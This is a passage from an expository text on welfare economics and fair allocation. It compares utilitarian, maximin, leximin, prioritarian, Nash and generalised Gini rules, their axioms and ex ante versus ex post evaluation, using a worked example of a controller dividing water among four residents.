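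Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont concluded in 1998 that the Pareto condition is at fault. People's beliefs about rock do not deserve the same deference as their tastes, on which they are the final authority. This is persuasive in the drilling case, where the two residents agree only because their beliefs about the odds conflict, so at least one of them must be badly wrong. The controller could then apply the condition using a single set of probabilities, perhaps a geologist's, and the theorem would hold again. A Markov decision process already works this way, since it has one transition function for everybody. The drawback is that the controller may refuse something that every resident wants.

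### Doing without expected utility

Harsanyi also endorsed an argument that Marcus Fleming published in 1952, which does not use probabilities. Its main premise, separability, is that if two outcomes differ only for two people, which outcome is better does not depend on how well off everyone else is. If there are at least three people and some technical conditions hold, separability makes it possible to measure everyone's welfare in the same moral units.

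A small gain for one valley resident serves as the unit. Each step up the hill resident's scale is a gain exactly as good as that unit. Separability keeps these steps the same size whatever the third person has. The outcome with more steps in total is better.

The result is again a sum of utilities, not necessarily of welfare, and without gambles, risk-neutrality can't be used to connect the two. A different premise can connect them, namely that multiplying everyone's welfare by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to everyone's, must not change which outcome is better. The sum of square roots violates this premise. It ranks (4, 4) and (1, 9) equally, but if everyone gains 5, it ranks (6, 14) above (9, 9). A prioritarian can answer that a rise of 5 for everyone ought to make a difference, because it matters how badly off people are in absolute terms.

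McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas went further in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (2020). They start from a single ranking of the prospects that any individual might face, and their conditions imply that we should compare social options as if we had an equal chance of being each person. This holds even if the ranking violates completeness, continuity and independence. Their result keeps Harsanyi's indifference to equality, and if the ranking satisfies independence, social options are again ranked by a total of expected utilities. So critics who reject only the expected utility axioms are still committed to the equal-chance comparison.

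### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons because it applies reasoning suited to a single life to a whole society. One person can sensibly accept a bad week in exchange for three good ones, since the person who suffers also benefits. Under A, the benefits to the three valley residents do not compensate the hill resident.

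Harsanyi's defenders can reply that none of his premises treats society as one large person. The Pareto condition makes the moral ranking depend on what is good for individuals and excludes what he called "the separate interests of a superindividual state". The observer also imagines each of the four lives separately, from the point of view of the person living it.

This only partly answers the charge. The premises are individualistic about what matters, but the charge is about trade-offs, and the Pareto condition alone doesn't settle any. It can't rank A against C, because A is better for the valley residents and C is better for the hill resident. The trade-off enters when we require the overall ranking to satisfy the same axioms as one person's choices. Someone moved by Rawls's charge has most reason to question that premise. The observer has some chance of enjoying the valley's 10, but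 the hill resident has none, and she can fairly ask why a gamble she never took should decide how much water she gets.

### Total and average welfare

Harsanyi noted in 1955 that the mean and the sum of utilities define the same welfare function, apart from an irrelevant constant. This is true when the number of people is fixed, but the two can rank options differently when a decision affects how many people will be born. Suppose a planner is choosing between a small settlement of 4 people with a welfare of 6 each and a large one of 10 people with a welfare of 3 each. The large settlement has the higher total, 30 against 24, but the small one has the higher average, 6 against 3.

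An observer who has an equal chance of being anyone who will live there prefers the small settlement. The reference entry *Harsanyi, John C* (2015) accordingly presents his arguments as a case for average utilitarianism. But this observer assumes she will exist. If she had an equal chance of being any of ten possible people, and never existing counted as 0, her expected welfare would be 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 with the small settlement and 3 with the large one, so she would prefer the large one, which has the higher total.

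Both views have consequences that are hard to accept. If a fifth person with a welfare of 5 were born into the small settlement and affected nobody else, the average would fall to 5.8, so her birth would make things worse on the average view. If four people at 1 also lived in a distant town, her birth would raise the overall average from 3.5 to about 3.7 and count as an improvement, although her life and her neighbours' lives would be the same. The total view avoids this problem but ranks 241 people at 0.1 above 4 people at 6, a version of what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

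When the number of people can vary, the planner also has to decide which level of welfare counts as zero, the point at which a life is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Subtracting 2 from everyone's welfare makes no difference to a choice between options for the same four residents. In the settlement case, however, it changes the totals to 16 for the small settlement and 10 for the large one, which reverses the ranking.

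## Giving more weight to the worse off

Under option A, the hill resident has a welfare of 1 and each valley resident has 10, but a gain of 5 raises the total by 5 whoever receives it. People who find this wrong want a rule that gives extra weight to the worse off. Economists have proposed several such rules, which would lead the water controller to choose different options. The rules differ in how much the better off must give up for a small gain to someone worse off, and in what the welfare numbers have to measure.

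### Maximin and leximin

Maximin ranks options by the welfare of the worst-off person:

W = min(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)

The minimum is 1 under A, 3 under B and 6 under C, so the controller chooses C. Welfare above the minimum has no influence on the choice. Suppose a fourth option, D, gives each valley resident 9 and the hill resident 6. Maximin ranks C and D equally, although D is better for three people and worse for nobody.

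Leximin avoids this result. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describe it as a modified maximin that moves on to the next-worst-off people when the worst off tie. The controller sorts each option's numbers from lowest to highest and chooses the option with the higher number at the first position where the lists differ. D becomes (6, 9, 9, 9) and C stays (6, 6, 6, 6), so the controller chooses D because its second number is higher.

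A tiny change in welfare can reverse a leximin ranking. The list (100, 100, 100, 6) ranks above C, but lowering the 6 to 5.999 moves it below C. No continuous formula behaves like this, so a program usually applies leximin by comparing sorted lists.

Neither rule aims at equality as such. Both prefer (100, 100, 100, 7) to C, because the lowest number is higher.

### Prioritarianism and Nash welfare

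Prioritarianism is the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. The controller applies a function g to each person's welfare and adds up the results:

W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

The function g always rises, but more and more slowly (it is strictly concave). If g is the square root, raising the hill resident from 1 to 4 adds 1 to the total. Raising a valley resident from 9 to 16 also adds 1, so a gain of 3 for the hill resident counts as much as a gain of 7 for someone much better off.

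Giving more weight to the worse off differs from the common assumption that each extra pound adds less to a person's welfare than the one before. As d'Aspremont and Gevers point out, that assumption already leads a utilitarian to divide income equally between people who differ only in name. Prioritarians also give less weight to gains in welfare itself when they go to people who are better off.

Someone still has to choose g, and the decision depends on that choice. Square roots favour A and logarithms favour B. With g(w) = −1/w, which flattens out faster, the totals are −1.30 for A, −0.71 for B and −0.67 for C, so the controller chooses C.

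Nash welfare, which derives from John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, multiplies the numbers:

W = w₁ · w₂ · … · wₙ

The products are 1,000 for A, 1,536 for B and 1,296 for C, so the controller chooses B. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so Nash welfare gives the same ranking as prioritarianism with logarithms when all the numbers are positive.

Proportional changes in welfare determine the ranking. Moving from A to B multiplies the hill resident's welfare by 3 and each valley resident's by 0.8. The product changes by a factor of 3 · 0.8³ = 1.54, so B is better than A. Moving from B to C multiplies her welfare by 2 and each of theirs by 0.75. The product changes by a factor of 2 · 0.75³ = 0.84, so C is worse than B.

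Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, is zero whenever anyone's utility is zero, however well the others fare. If every option leaves somebody without usable water, all the options score zero and the controller cannot use Nash welfare to choose among them.

### From the average to the minimum

The average, Nash welfare and maximin all belong to one family, the power means:

M_p = ((w₁ᵖ + w₂ᵖ + … + wₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

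Setting p to 1 gives the average, which ranks options for a fixed group as the sum does. The formula approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the Nash product, as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. Every finite p below 1 gives a prioritarian ranking.

| p | A | B | C | Choice | Largest valley loss per unit of hill gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 7.75 | 6.75 | 6 | A | 1 |
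| ½ | 6.87 | 6.52 | 6 | A | 3.2 |
| 0 (Nash welfare) | 5.62 | 6.26 | 6 | B | 10 |
| −1 | 3.08 | 5.65 | 6 | C | 100 |
| −∞ (maximin) | 1 | 3 | 6 | C | No limit |

The last column shows how much a valley resident at 10 may lose for each unit that the hill resident gains from a starting point of 1, if both changes are small. For finite p, this rate is 10^(1 − p).

The controller chooses A when p is above about 0.30, B when p is between about −0.44 and 0.30, and C when p is lower. The switches at 0.30 and −0.44 correspond to rates of about 5 and 28. A designer will probably find it easier to judge whether the hill resident's gain is worth five times as much as a valley resident's than whether p should be 0.3.

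### Weights that depend on rank

The generalised Gini function sorts people by welfare and gives the largest weight to the person at the bottom:

W = ω₁w₍₁₎ + ω₂w₍₂₎ + … + ωₙw₍ₙ₎

Here w₍₁₎ is the lowest welfare, w₍₂₎ the next lowest, and so on. The weights are positive, fall from each rank to the next and add up to 1. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) explain in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that positive weights ensure that a gain for anyone counts as an improvement, sorting makes it irrelevant who has which level of welfare, and falling weights favour a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one.

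In *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024) define the same function without sorting. They try every way of assigning the weights to people and take the lowest result, which always comes from putting the largest weight on the smallest number. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives maximin. The function approaches leximin as each weight becomes far larger than the next.

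The name comes from the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. With four people and weights in the proportions 7, 5, 3 and 1, the function equals average welfare multiplied by one minus that coefficient. The scores are then 6.06 for A, 5.81 for B and 6 for C, so A ranks first.

No choice of weights makes B win. The hill resident has the lowest number under A and B, and everyone is equal under C. Her weight is therefore ω₁, and the valley residents share the remaining 1 − ω₁:

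- A scores 10 − 9ω₁.
- B scores 8 − 5ω₁.
- C scores 6.

B beats A only if ω₁ is above 1/2 and beats C only if ω₁ is below 2/5, so B can never beat both. The controller chooses A when ω₁ is below 4/9 and C when ω₁ is above 4/9.

Comparing B with the point halfway between A and C explains this result. The halfway point would give each valley resident 8 and the hill resident 3.5, which is as good as B for the valley and better for the hill. A coin toss between A and C would give everyone these amounts in expectation. With fixed weights, the halfway point's score is the average of the scores of A and C. This average exceeds B's score, so at least one of A and C must also exceed it. Nash welfare can choose B because its score for the halfway point, 8³ · 3.5 = 1,792, is not the average of its scores for A and C but is well above both.

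The argument depends on the hill resident having the lowest number, or tying for it, in every option. Suppose two people face the options (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With a weight of 0.9 on the lower number and 0.1 on the higher, the Gini function scores them 1, 1 and 4, so (4, 4) ranks first. A fixed weight for each named person could never rank (4, 4) first, because one of the unequal options would always score at least as high as their midpoint, (5, 5).

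### Changing the scale of the numbers

Suppose an engineer finds that the hill resident's welfare should have been measured on a scale ten times as large. Her numbers become 10, 30 and 60, and the valley's stay the same. The totals are now 40 for A, 54 for B and 78 for C, so maximising the sum selects C. The minimums are 10, 8 and 6, so maximin selects A. The Nash products are 10,000, 15,360 and 12,960, so Nash welfare still selects B.

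Other changes affect the rules differently:

| Rule | Original numbers | Hill numbers times 10 | Hill numbers plus 10 | Logarithm of everyone's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | C | A | B |
| Nash welfare | B | B | A | C |
| Maximin | C | A | A | C |

Each rule keeps its original choice only under the change that preserves what it compares. The sum compares differences, Nash welfare compares ratios, and maximin compares the order of all the numbers.

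A designer can use this pattern to choose a rule based on which part of the data is least reliable. The sum is safer than Nash welfare when the units are sound but the zero points are doubtful, while Nash welfare is safer when each person's zero is clear but the units may not match. Fan and colleagues value the fact that Nash welfare doesn't require matching units, because engineers don't have to tune the relative scale of each user's rewards.

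Nash welfare has this protection because it leaves out information that could matter. With the corrected numbers, A gives everyone 10, while B gives each valley resident 8 and the hill resident 30. Nash welfare favours B, which takes from three people to help someone who was no worse off than they were. Nash welfare favours the worse off only if the numbers are on a common scale. Without one, it still ranks the options, but nobody can tell whether the option it ranks first helps the worse off.

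### The conditions in words and symbols

Economists compare these rules by listing conditions, or axioms, that a good ranking might meet. Below, w and v are two welfare lists for the same people. The symbol ≽ means "at least as good as", ≻ means "better than", and ~ means "equally good".

- Strong Pareto: if nobody is worse off and somebody is better off, the change is an improvement. If wᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every i, and wᵢ > vᵢ for some i, then w ≻ v. Weak Pareto requires this only when everyone is better off.
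- Anonymity: names don't matter. If w is a reordering of v, then w ~ v.
- Separability: people whom a choice doesn't affect have no influence on it. If wᵢ = vᵢ for some people, replacing both numbers with any other shared value leaves the ranking of w and v unchanged.
- Pigou–Dalton transfer: moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without loss, is an improvement if the amount is smaller than the gap between them. If wᵢ = vᵢ + δ and wⱼ = vⱼ − δ, with vⱼ − vᵢ > δ > 0 and everyone else unchanged, then w ≻ v.
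- Hammond equity: a gain for the worse-off of two people justifies any loss to the other who stays better off. If vᵢ < wᵢ < wⱼ < vⱼ and everyone else is unchanged, then w ≽ v.
- Scale invariance: each person's unit is arbitrary. For any positive multipliers a₁, …, aₙ, w ≽ v exactly when (a₁w₁, …, aₙwₙ) ≽ (a₁v₁, …, aₙvₙ).
- Continuity: tiny changes in welfare never cause a sudden reversal. The lists at least as good as w form a closed set, and so do the lists no better than w.

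A Pigou–Dalton transfer might change (1, 10) to (3, 8), where one person gains exactly what the other loses. Hammond equity also ranks (2, 3) above (1, 10), although one person loses 7 and the other gains 1.

All the rules below satisfy anonymity when each person has the same weight or function. The row for Nash welfare assumes positive numbers.

| Rule | Strong Pareto | Separability | Pigou–Dalton | Hammond equity | Scale invariance | Continuity |
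|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | Yes | No (indifferent) | No | No | Yes |
| Maximin | No (weak only) | No | No (never worse) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Prioritarian sum | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only with logarithms | Yes |
| Nash welfare | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Generalised Gini | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The Gini function fails separability because one person's level can change another person's rank, and therefore their weight. Suppose there are three people, and the weights are 0.6 for the worst off, 0.3 for the next and 0.1 for the best off. A change raises the first person from 2 to 4, lowers the second from 10 to 5 and leaves the third unaffected. If the third person is at 0, the score rises from 1.6 to 1.7. If the third person is at 12, the score falls from 5.4 to 5.1. Whether the function counts the change as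 an improvement therefore depends on the level of someone the change does not affect.

### Which condition does the work

For the sum, the decisive condition is that adding a separate constant to each person's numbers makes no difference. d'Aspremont and Gevers adapt a short proof by John Milnor, which is easy to follow with the lists (7, 3) and (5, 5):

1. By anonymity, (7, 3) is as good as (3, 7).
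2. Subtract 3 from the first person's number in both lists and 5 from the second person's. The lists become (0, 2) and (2, 0), and their ranking stays the same.
3. By anonymity, these two lists are equally good, so (7, 3) and (5, 5) are too.

The same procedure works for any two lists with equal totals, and strong Pareto then ranks lists with higher totals above lists with lower ones. Someone who thinks (5, 5) is better than (7, 3) must reject the subtraction, because it discards the information about who was worse off.

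For leximin, Hammond equity is decisive. In 1976 Peter Hammond proved that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity, a result that Bosmans and Ooghe describe as classic. The water example shows how a condition about two people can decide a conflict between one person and three. Starting from A, Hammond equity permits these steps, each of which takes 4 from one valley resident and gives 1 to the hill resident:

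(10, 10, 10, 1) → (6, 10, 10, 2) → (6, 6, 10, 3) → (6, 6, 6, 4)

Each list is at least as good as the one before. Strong Pareto makes (6, 6, 6, 6) better than the last list, so C is better than A. With a thousand valley residents and smaller gains for the hill resident, the same kind of chain would lead from a list where everyone in the valley has 10 to one where everyone has 6. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond 1979) generalizes the step from pairs to whole societies by showing that, under certain conditions, a rule that settles every two-person conflict equitably, in a given sense, must settle all conflicts equitably in that sense. Anyone who accepts Hammond equity because it sounds modest for two people should therefore check whether they also accept it when the interests of a thousand people conflict with those of one.

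Hammond equity is a strong premise, but d'Aspremont and Gevers show that it can follow from a limit on information. If a rule may compare people's levels but not the sizes of their gains or losses, it must treat a choice between (1, 10) and (3, 8) in the same way as one between (1, 1000) and (2, 3), because the four numbers come in the same order both times. With separability, the rule must either favour the worse-off person in every such conflict or favour the better-off person in every one. Ruling out the second policy leaves leximin. Leximin's extreme trade-offs can therefore result from leaving out the size of a loss, such as the fall from 1000 to 3, rather than from an extreme concern for the worse off.

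Miyagishima (2010), in *A characterization of the maximin social ordering*, shows that Hammond equity, continuity and weak Pareto are enough to single out maximin. Without Hammond equity, other rankings are possible. Blackorby and Bossert report that a continuous, anonymous ranking that satisfies weak Pareto and compares only levels must depend on a single position in the sorted list of levels, which could be the lowest, the middle or the highest.

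Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem by Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers that rules out most compromises between the sum and leximin when both levels and gains are comparable. With at least three people, a ranking that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and a minimal condition against always favouring the better off must either be leximin or follow the sum whenever the totals differ. The Gini function avoids this result only by giving up separability.

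A prioritarian who wants to keep separability needs more information than comparable levels and gains provide. Under the same theorem's conditions, with continuity added, Blackorby and Bossert list two families of rules:

- If the zero is meaningful but the unit is arbitrary, the ranking uses powers of welfare. Negative numbers may have a heavier weight than positive ones.
- If the unit is meaningful but the zero is arbitrary, the ranking uses the ordinary sum or g(w) = −e^(−γw), where γ sets how strongly the rule favours the worse off.

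The controller's choice can change if the designer relies on the wrong feature of the scale. Nash welfare requires a true zero, and adding 10 to everyone's welfare changes its choice from B to A. The exponential rule requires a true unit. With γ = 0.1 it chooses A, but if a change of unit doubles every number, it chooses B.

Cousins gives a related result for groups of different sizes. If group i has a share sᵢ of the total weight and an average welfare of wᵢ, the weighted power mean is:

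M_p = (s₁w₁ᵖ + s₂w₂ᵖ + … + sₙwₙᵖ)^(1/p)

The theorem starts with conditions much like those above. It needs separability to arrive at a sum of transformed numbers, because the Gini function is also continuous, anonymous and responsive to gains but isn't such a sum. If a common change of scale must also leave the ranking unchanged, the transformation can only be a power or a logarithm. Pigou–Dalton, in a form that allows indifference, requires p to be at most 1. Two further conditions fix the units by requiring that overall welfare double when every entry doubles and equal 1 when every entry is 1. They don't affect the ranking, but they let a designer compare a group's welfare directly with the overall figure.

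Group weights still matter between the extremes. If the valley and the hill have equal weights, the geometric means are 3.2 for A, 4.9 for B and 6 for C, so C is the best option under Nash welfare instead of B. Under maximin, the weights make no difference as long as every group has some weight.

Cousins also considers systems that measure harm, such as the error rate of a facial recognition program. A fair rule then minimises a power mean with p of at least 1, so that larger harms count for more. Suppose full supply is worth 10 and harm is the shortfall from 10. The harms are (0, 0, 0, 9) under A, (2, 2, 2, 7) under B and (4, 4, 4, 4) under C. With p = 2, the sums of squares are 81, 61 and 64, so the controller chooses B. Except at the two extremes, minimising a power mean of harm generally differs from maximising a power mean of welfare, because harm is zero at full supply, where welfare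 is 10.

The harm version is also easier to estimate from imperfect data. For p of at least 1, the error in the overall figure never exceeds the largest error in any group's figure. Nash welfare can magnify errors when a group's welfare is near zero. If a survey recorded the hill resident's welfare under A as 0.1 instead of 1, the geometric mean would fall from 5.62 to 3.16, a drop of almost 2.5 from an error of 0.9.

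### Rawls's argument for maximin

The theorems show what each rule assumes, but not whether anyone should give so much priority to the worst off. Rawls's theory of justice contains the best-known argument for doing so. *Two Interpretations of the Difference Principle* sets out his two principles. The first guarantees equal basic liberties. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and, in the part called the difference principle, permits social and economic inequalities only if they improve the position of the least advantaged.

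Rawls imagined people choosing principles behind the veil of ignorance. He thought that maximin, though not a good rule for every risky choice, suited this one for three reasons. The people choosing have no sound basis for estimating the probability of ending up in any position. They care little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin would secure. And the alternatives might leave them in a position they could hardly accept.

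The last two reasons depend on what the numbers represent. If a welfare of 6 is enough for a decent life and 1 means carrying water up the hill every day, a cautious person has a good reason to choose C. If 1 is already comfortable, she has much less reason to give up a chance at 10.

Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, presents the choice as a game in which one player, the Dæmon, creates a world and the other, the Angel, then decides whose life the Dæmon must live. The Angel always chooses the worst life, so the Dæmon does best by making the worst life as good as possible.

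The game also links Rawls's rule to Harsanyi's. If the Angel must give everyone's position the same probability, the Dæmon maximises the average. In an intermediate case, the Angel may choose the probabilities, but none may exceed a fixed cap. The Dæmon then maximises a rank-weighted function in which some weights may be equal. In the water example, the Dæmon switches from A to C when the cap passes 4/9. Someone behind the veil could therefore choose C without treating the worst position as certain. She would only need to guard against a 4 in 9 chance of living on the hill, instead of the 1 in 4 chance that Harsanyi assumed.

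Maximin over individuals simplifies Rawls's view. He was concerned with society's basic institutions, and he measured people's shares of goods such as income and opportunity rather than their welfare. *Who are the least advantaged?* points out that most writers use leximin over individuals, although Rawls called the difference principle a "limited aggregative principle" and had a least advantaged group in mind. If that group were the worse-off half of the residents, its average welfare would be 5.5 under A and B and 6 under C. C would still be best, but by much less than under maximin.

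### Harsanyi's reply

In his 1975 paper on Rawls, Harsanyi objected that maximin leads to absurd decisions. He imagined someone in New York who has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one nearby and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job she must fly there, and the plane has a tiny chance of crashing. The worst outcome of going to Chicago is death, so under maximin she must take the New York job. The rule would also require her to avoid any activity with even a remote chance of disaster, however much she expected to gain.

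Harsanyi concluded that maximin doesn't avoid the need for probabilities. A person who follows it acts as if the worst outcome were almost certain, which is a stranger assumption than giving every position an equal chance. This is a good argument against maximin as a general rule for risk, but a weaker one against Rawls. Rawls's conditions for using maximin don't hold in Harsanyi's example of a traveller who must fly to take a better job, because the traveller knows that crashes are rare and cares a great deal about the job.

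In another example, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully. The other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. If the cancer patient is worse off either way, the difference principle favours treating him, even though the healthy patient would lose decades of life. Harsanyi thought the doctor should treat the patient who would benefit more.

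Rawls replied that he meant the difference principle for the basic structure of society, not for small-scale decisions such as a doctor's. This answers the doctor example, but a health ministry faces the same conflict when it divides a national budget between treatments. The reply also means that his argument offers little direct support for using maximin in a machine that allocates water between four people. A designer who wants to use it there needs a separate reason, such as that nobody should fall below a certain level of supply. That reason would support guaranteeing a minimum, but it would no longer apply once everyone was above that level.

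A prioritarian can accept much of Harsanyi's objection. If we add up the logarithms of utilities, a large enough gain for the healthy patient outweighs a small one for the cancer patient, even though the cancer patient's gain gets extra weight. The power means have a parameter that sets how much extra weight the worse off get. Under maximin and leximin, any gain for the worst off outweighs a gain for someone better off, however large.

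Some defenders of the difference principle no longer rely on choice behind a veil. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, revises Rawls's idea of reciprocity so that it matters morally whether a particular person is better or worse off than that same person could have been. The hill resident at 1 could have had 6, and each valley resident at 6 could have had 10. An anonymous rule that scores each list separately does not record these comparisons. If Otsuka is right, the strongest justification for the difference principle may rest on information that the maximin formula leaves out.

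### The levelling-down objection

Harsanyi also argued in 1955 that social judgements should give no weight to reducing inequalities of welfare. Sen examines this claim in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*. Many philosophers disagree with Harsanyi, but those who value equality for its own sake face what Derek Parfit called the levelling-down objection.

Suppose that option A is in place and a leak reduces each valley resident from 10 to 1. Everyone now has 1, so the inequality has disappeared, but nobody is better off and three people are much worse off. Someone who thinks that inequality is bad in itself must say that the leak made things better in one respect. Critics of this view find it hard to see how a change that is better for nobody could be better in any respect.

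Egalitarians don't have to recommend the leak. The generalised Gini function satisfies strong Pareto, so levelling down always lowers its score. With weights in the proportions 7, 5, 3 and 1, the leak lowers the score from 6.06 to 1. The score is the average multiplied by a factor that reflects inequality, which gives 7.75 × 0.78 before the leak and 1 × 1 after it. The inequality factor improves, but the fall in the average is far larger. An egalitarian can accept this description and say that fairness is one value among several, so a fairer situation can still be much worse.

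Prioritarians say they escape the objection because they don't value equality in itself. They care about the hill resident because of how badly off she is, not how she compares with the valley residents. Parfit compared this to people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe whether or not anyone lives lower down. The leak lowers g(w) for each valley resident and leaves it unchanged for the hill resident, so on this view the leak improves nothing.

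The formula alone doesn't guarantee the escape, because one can rewrite a prioritarian score in the egalitarian way. Under A, the geometric mean of 5.62 is the average of 7.75 multiplied by 0.73, and the leak raises that factor to 1 as well. Prioritarians can answer that this factor is a by-product of the arithmetic and doesn't represent anything they value. The escape therefore depends on their reason for using the formula.

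The two views differ more clearly over separability, and neither position seems obviously mistaken. In the three-person Gini example, one person's rise from 2 to 4 was worth another's fall from 10 to 5 only when the unaffected third person was at 0. A prioritarian thinks the third person's level should make no difference, while an egalitarian may think it should, because it changes how the other two compare with the rest of their society.

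Prioritarians also have to say how badly off people are in absolute terms. Zero has a clear meaning for a water supply, but a designer who uses logarithms of a person's overall welfare has to decide where zero lies, and that decision can determine who gets the water.

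## Risk: fair chances or fair outcomes

Each option in the water example has a result that is known for certain, but most real decisions involve chance. A controller can also introduce chance deliberately by tossing a coin to choose between two options. Anyone using a formula such as the minimum or the product must then also specify whether it applies to each person's prospects or to each possible result.

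Suppose state of the world s has probability pₛ and gives person i a welfare of wᵢₛ. The person's expected welfare is E[wᵢ] = Σ pₛ · wᵢₛ. A welfare function W can then rank risky options in two ways:

- Ex ante ("before the event"): W(E[w₁], E[w₂], …, E[wₙ]). The planner averages over chance for each person, then combines the people.
- Ex post ("after the event"): Σ pₛ · W(w₁ₛ, w₂ₛ, …, wₙₛ). The planner combines the people in each possible result, then averages over chance.

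A utilitarian sum gives the same result whether we take expectations before or after combining people's welfare, but functions that favour the worse off can give different results. Harsanyi's theorem uses the ex ante Pareto condition, which applies to prospects. Mongin and Pivato explain that in the ex post version, unanimity counts only after the uncertainty is resolved.

### One good and two people

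The standard test case comes from Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's 1955 paper. Ann and Bob both want an indivisible good. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, assigns a welfare of 4 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other person. The planner can give it to Ann or toss a fair coin for it. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Bob a chance.

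This judgement conflicts with Harsanyi's premise that the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory. If names don't matter, giving the good to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob. Under the theory's independence axiom, replacing one outcome of a gamble with an equally good one doesn't change the gamble's value. If we replace "Ann gets it" with "Bob gets it" in the coin toss, Bob gets it either way. The toss is therefore exactly as good as giving it to either person outright.

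Many people still favor a coin toss. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. Judge Baldwin held that the crew should have drawn lots, both to put people with equal rights on an equal footing and to guard against "partiality and oppression". The second reason might persuade even a planner who cares only about results, because a lottery can keep a corrupt official from choosing his friends.

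According to Segal's *Randomization and Fairness*, Harsanyi replied that a lottery doesn't create an equal allocation, since one person still gets the good and the other gets nothing.

A third prospect shows what this reply leaves open. Suppose a coin decides whether there is enough for both people or for neither:

| Prospect | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Expected welfare | Ex ante maximin | Ex post maximin |
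|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Toss for it | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Both win or both lose | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |

The expected total is 4 in every row, so a utilitarian is indifferent between all three. Ex ante maximin ranks the toss equal to the shared gamble, although the toss is certain to leave one person with 4 and the other with nothing. Ex post maximin ranks the toss equal to favouring Ann, although the toss gives Bob a chance of getting 4.

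Someone who cares about both chances and results would probably rank the shared gamble first, the toss second and the gift to Ann last. Neither formula gives this ranking. *The Ethics of Intergenerational Risk* (2017) describes both concerns as appealing but apparently inconsistent. Averaging the two scores gives the ranking, with averages of 2, 1 and 0, but Fleurbaey objects that such a mixture combines the drawbacks of both approaches.

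### The coin between A and C

Suppose the water controller may toss a fair coin between A and C, which gives each valley resident an expected 8 and the hill resident 3.5. Under Nash welfare the two kinds of evaluation lead to different choices:

| Option | Ex ante: product of expected welfares | Ex post: expected geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 5.62 |
| B | 1,536 | 6.26 |
| C | 1,296 | 6.00 |
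| Coin between A and C | 1,792 | 5.81 |

The controller tosses the coin if it evaluates the options ex ante, and chooses B if it evaluates them ex post. The best possible lottery ex ante would be a coin weighted 52.5% towards A, but this raises the product only to about 1,794.

In the ex ante column, B scores higher than either A or C, yet a coin toss between A and C scores higher than B. This is odd because the toss is certain to produce an outcome that the controller ranks below B.

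The ex post column uses the geometric mean because, when everyone is equal, it is the welfare they share, so in those cases the planner ranks gambles as the residents do. The product ranks certain results in the same order as the geometric mean, but averaging products over chance makes the planner take too much risk. Suppose all four residents will share the same fate, with an even chance that everyone has 1 or everyone has 9. Each expects 5, so each would rather have a certain 7. The expected product is 3,281 for the gamble and 2,401 for the certain 7, so the planner would gamble against everyone's wishes. Adding up square roots would make the planner too cautious, choosing a certain 4.5 when everyone prefers the gamble.

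Maximin and the generalised Gini function each give the coin the same score under both methods (3.5 for maximin), because the hill resident has the lowest number, or ties for it, however the coin lands. For these two functions, the order of averaging matters only when chance changes who is worse off than whom, as it does for Ann and Bob.

### After the coin has landed

Suppose the controller tosses the coin and it lands on A. If the controller then re-evaluates its options, A scores 1,000 and another toss scores 1,792, so it tosses again. If the coin lands on A again, the same comparison applies. Critics of Diamond's view objected that a planner who valued the toss would keep tossing and never hand over the good.

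Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, answered a similar objection about individual choice. He argued that a risk someone has borne has been consumed, but can still matter to what should happen next. The hill resident had an even chance of C and lost, and a controller that tosses again treats her as if she had never had that chance.

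Epstein and Segal apply the idea to society with a formula. Suppose the first lottery had a probability α of leading to q, and it didn't. The planner should then judge each remaining option p by the ex ante score of the whole lottery, which gives q with probability α and p otherwise. For the controller, q is C and α is ½:

| What the controller does after the coin lands on A | Product, ignoring the first toss | Expected welfare, counting the first toss (valley, hill) | Product, counting the first toss |
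|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | 1,000 | (8, 3.5) | 1,792 |
| Toss again between A and C | 1,792 | (7, 4.75) | 1,629 |
| Switch to B | 1,536 | (7, 4.5) | 1,544 |
| Switch to C | 1,296 | (6, 6) | 1,296 |

Once the controller takes the first toss into account, it keeps A. This answers the objection that it would toss forever, but it does not show that keeping A is fair. Another example from Epstein and Segal gives more reason to doubt that it is.

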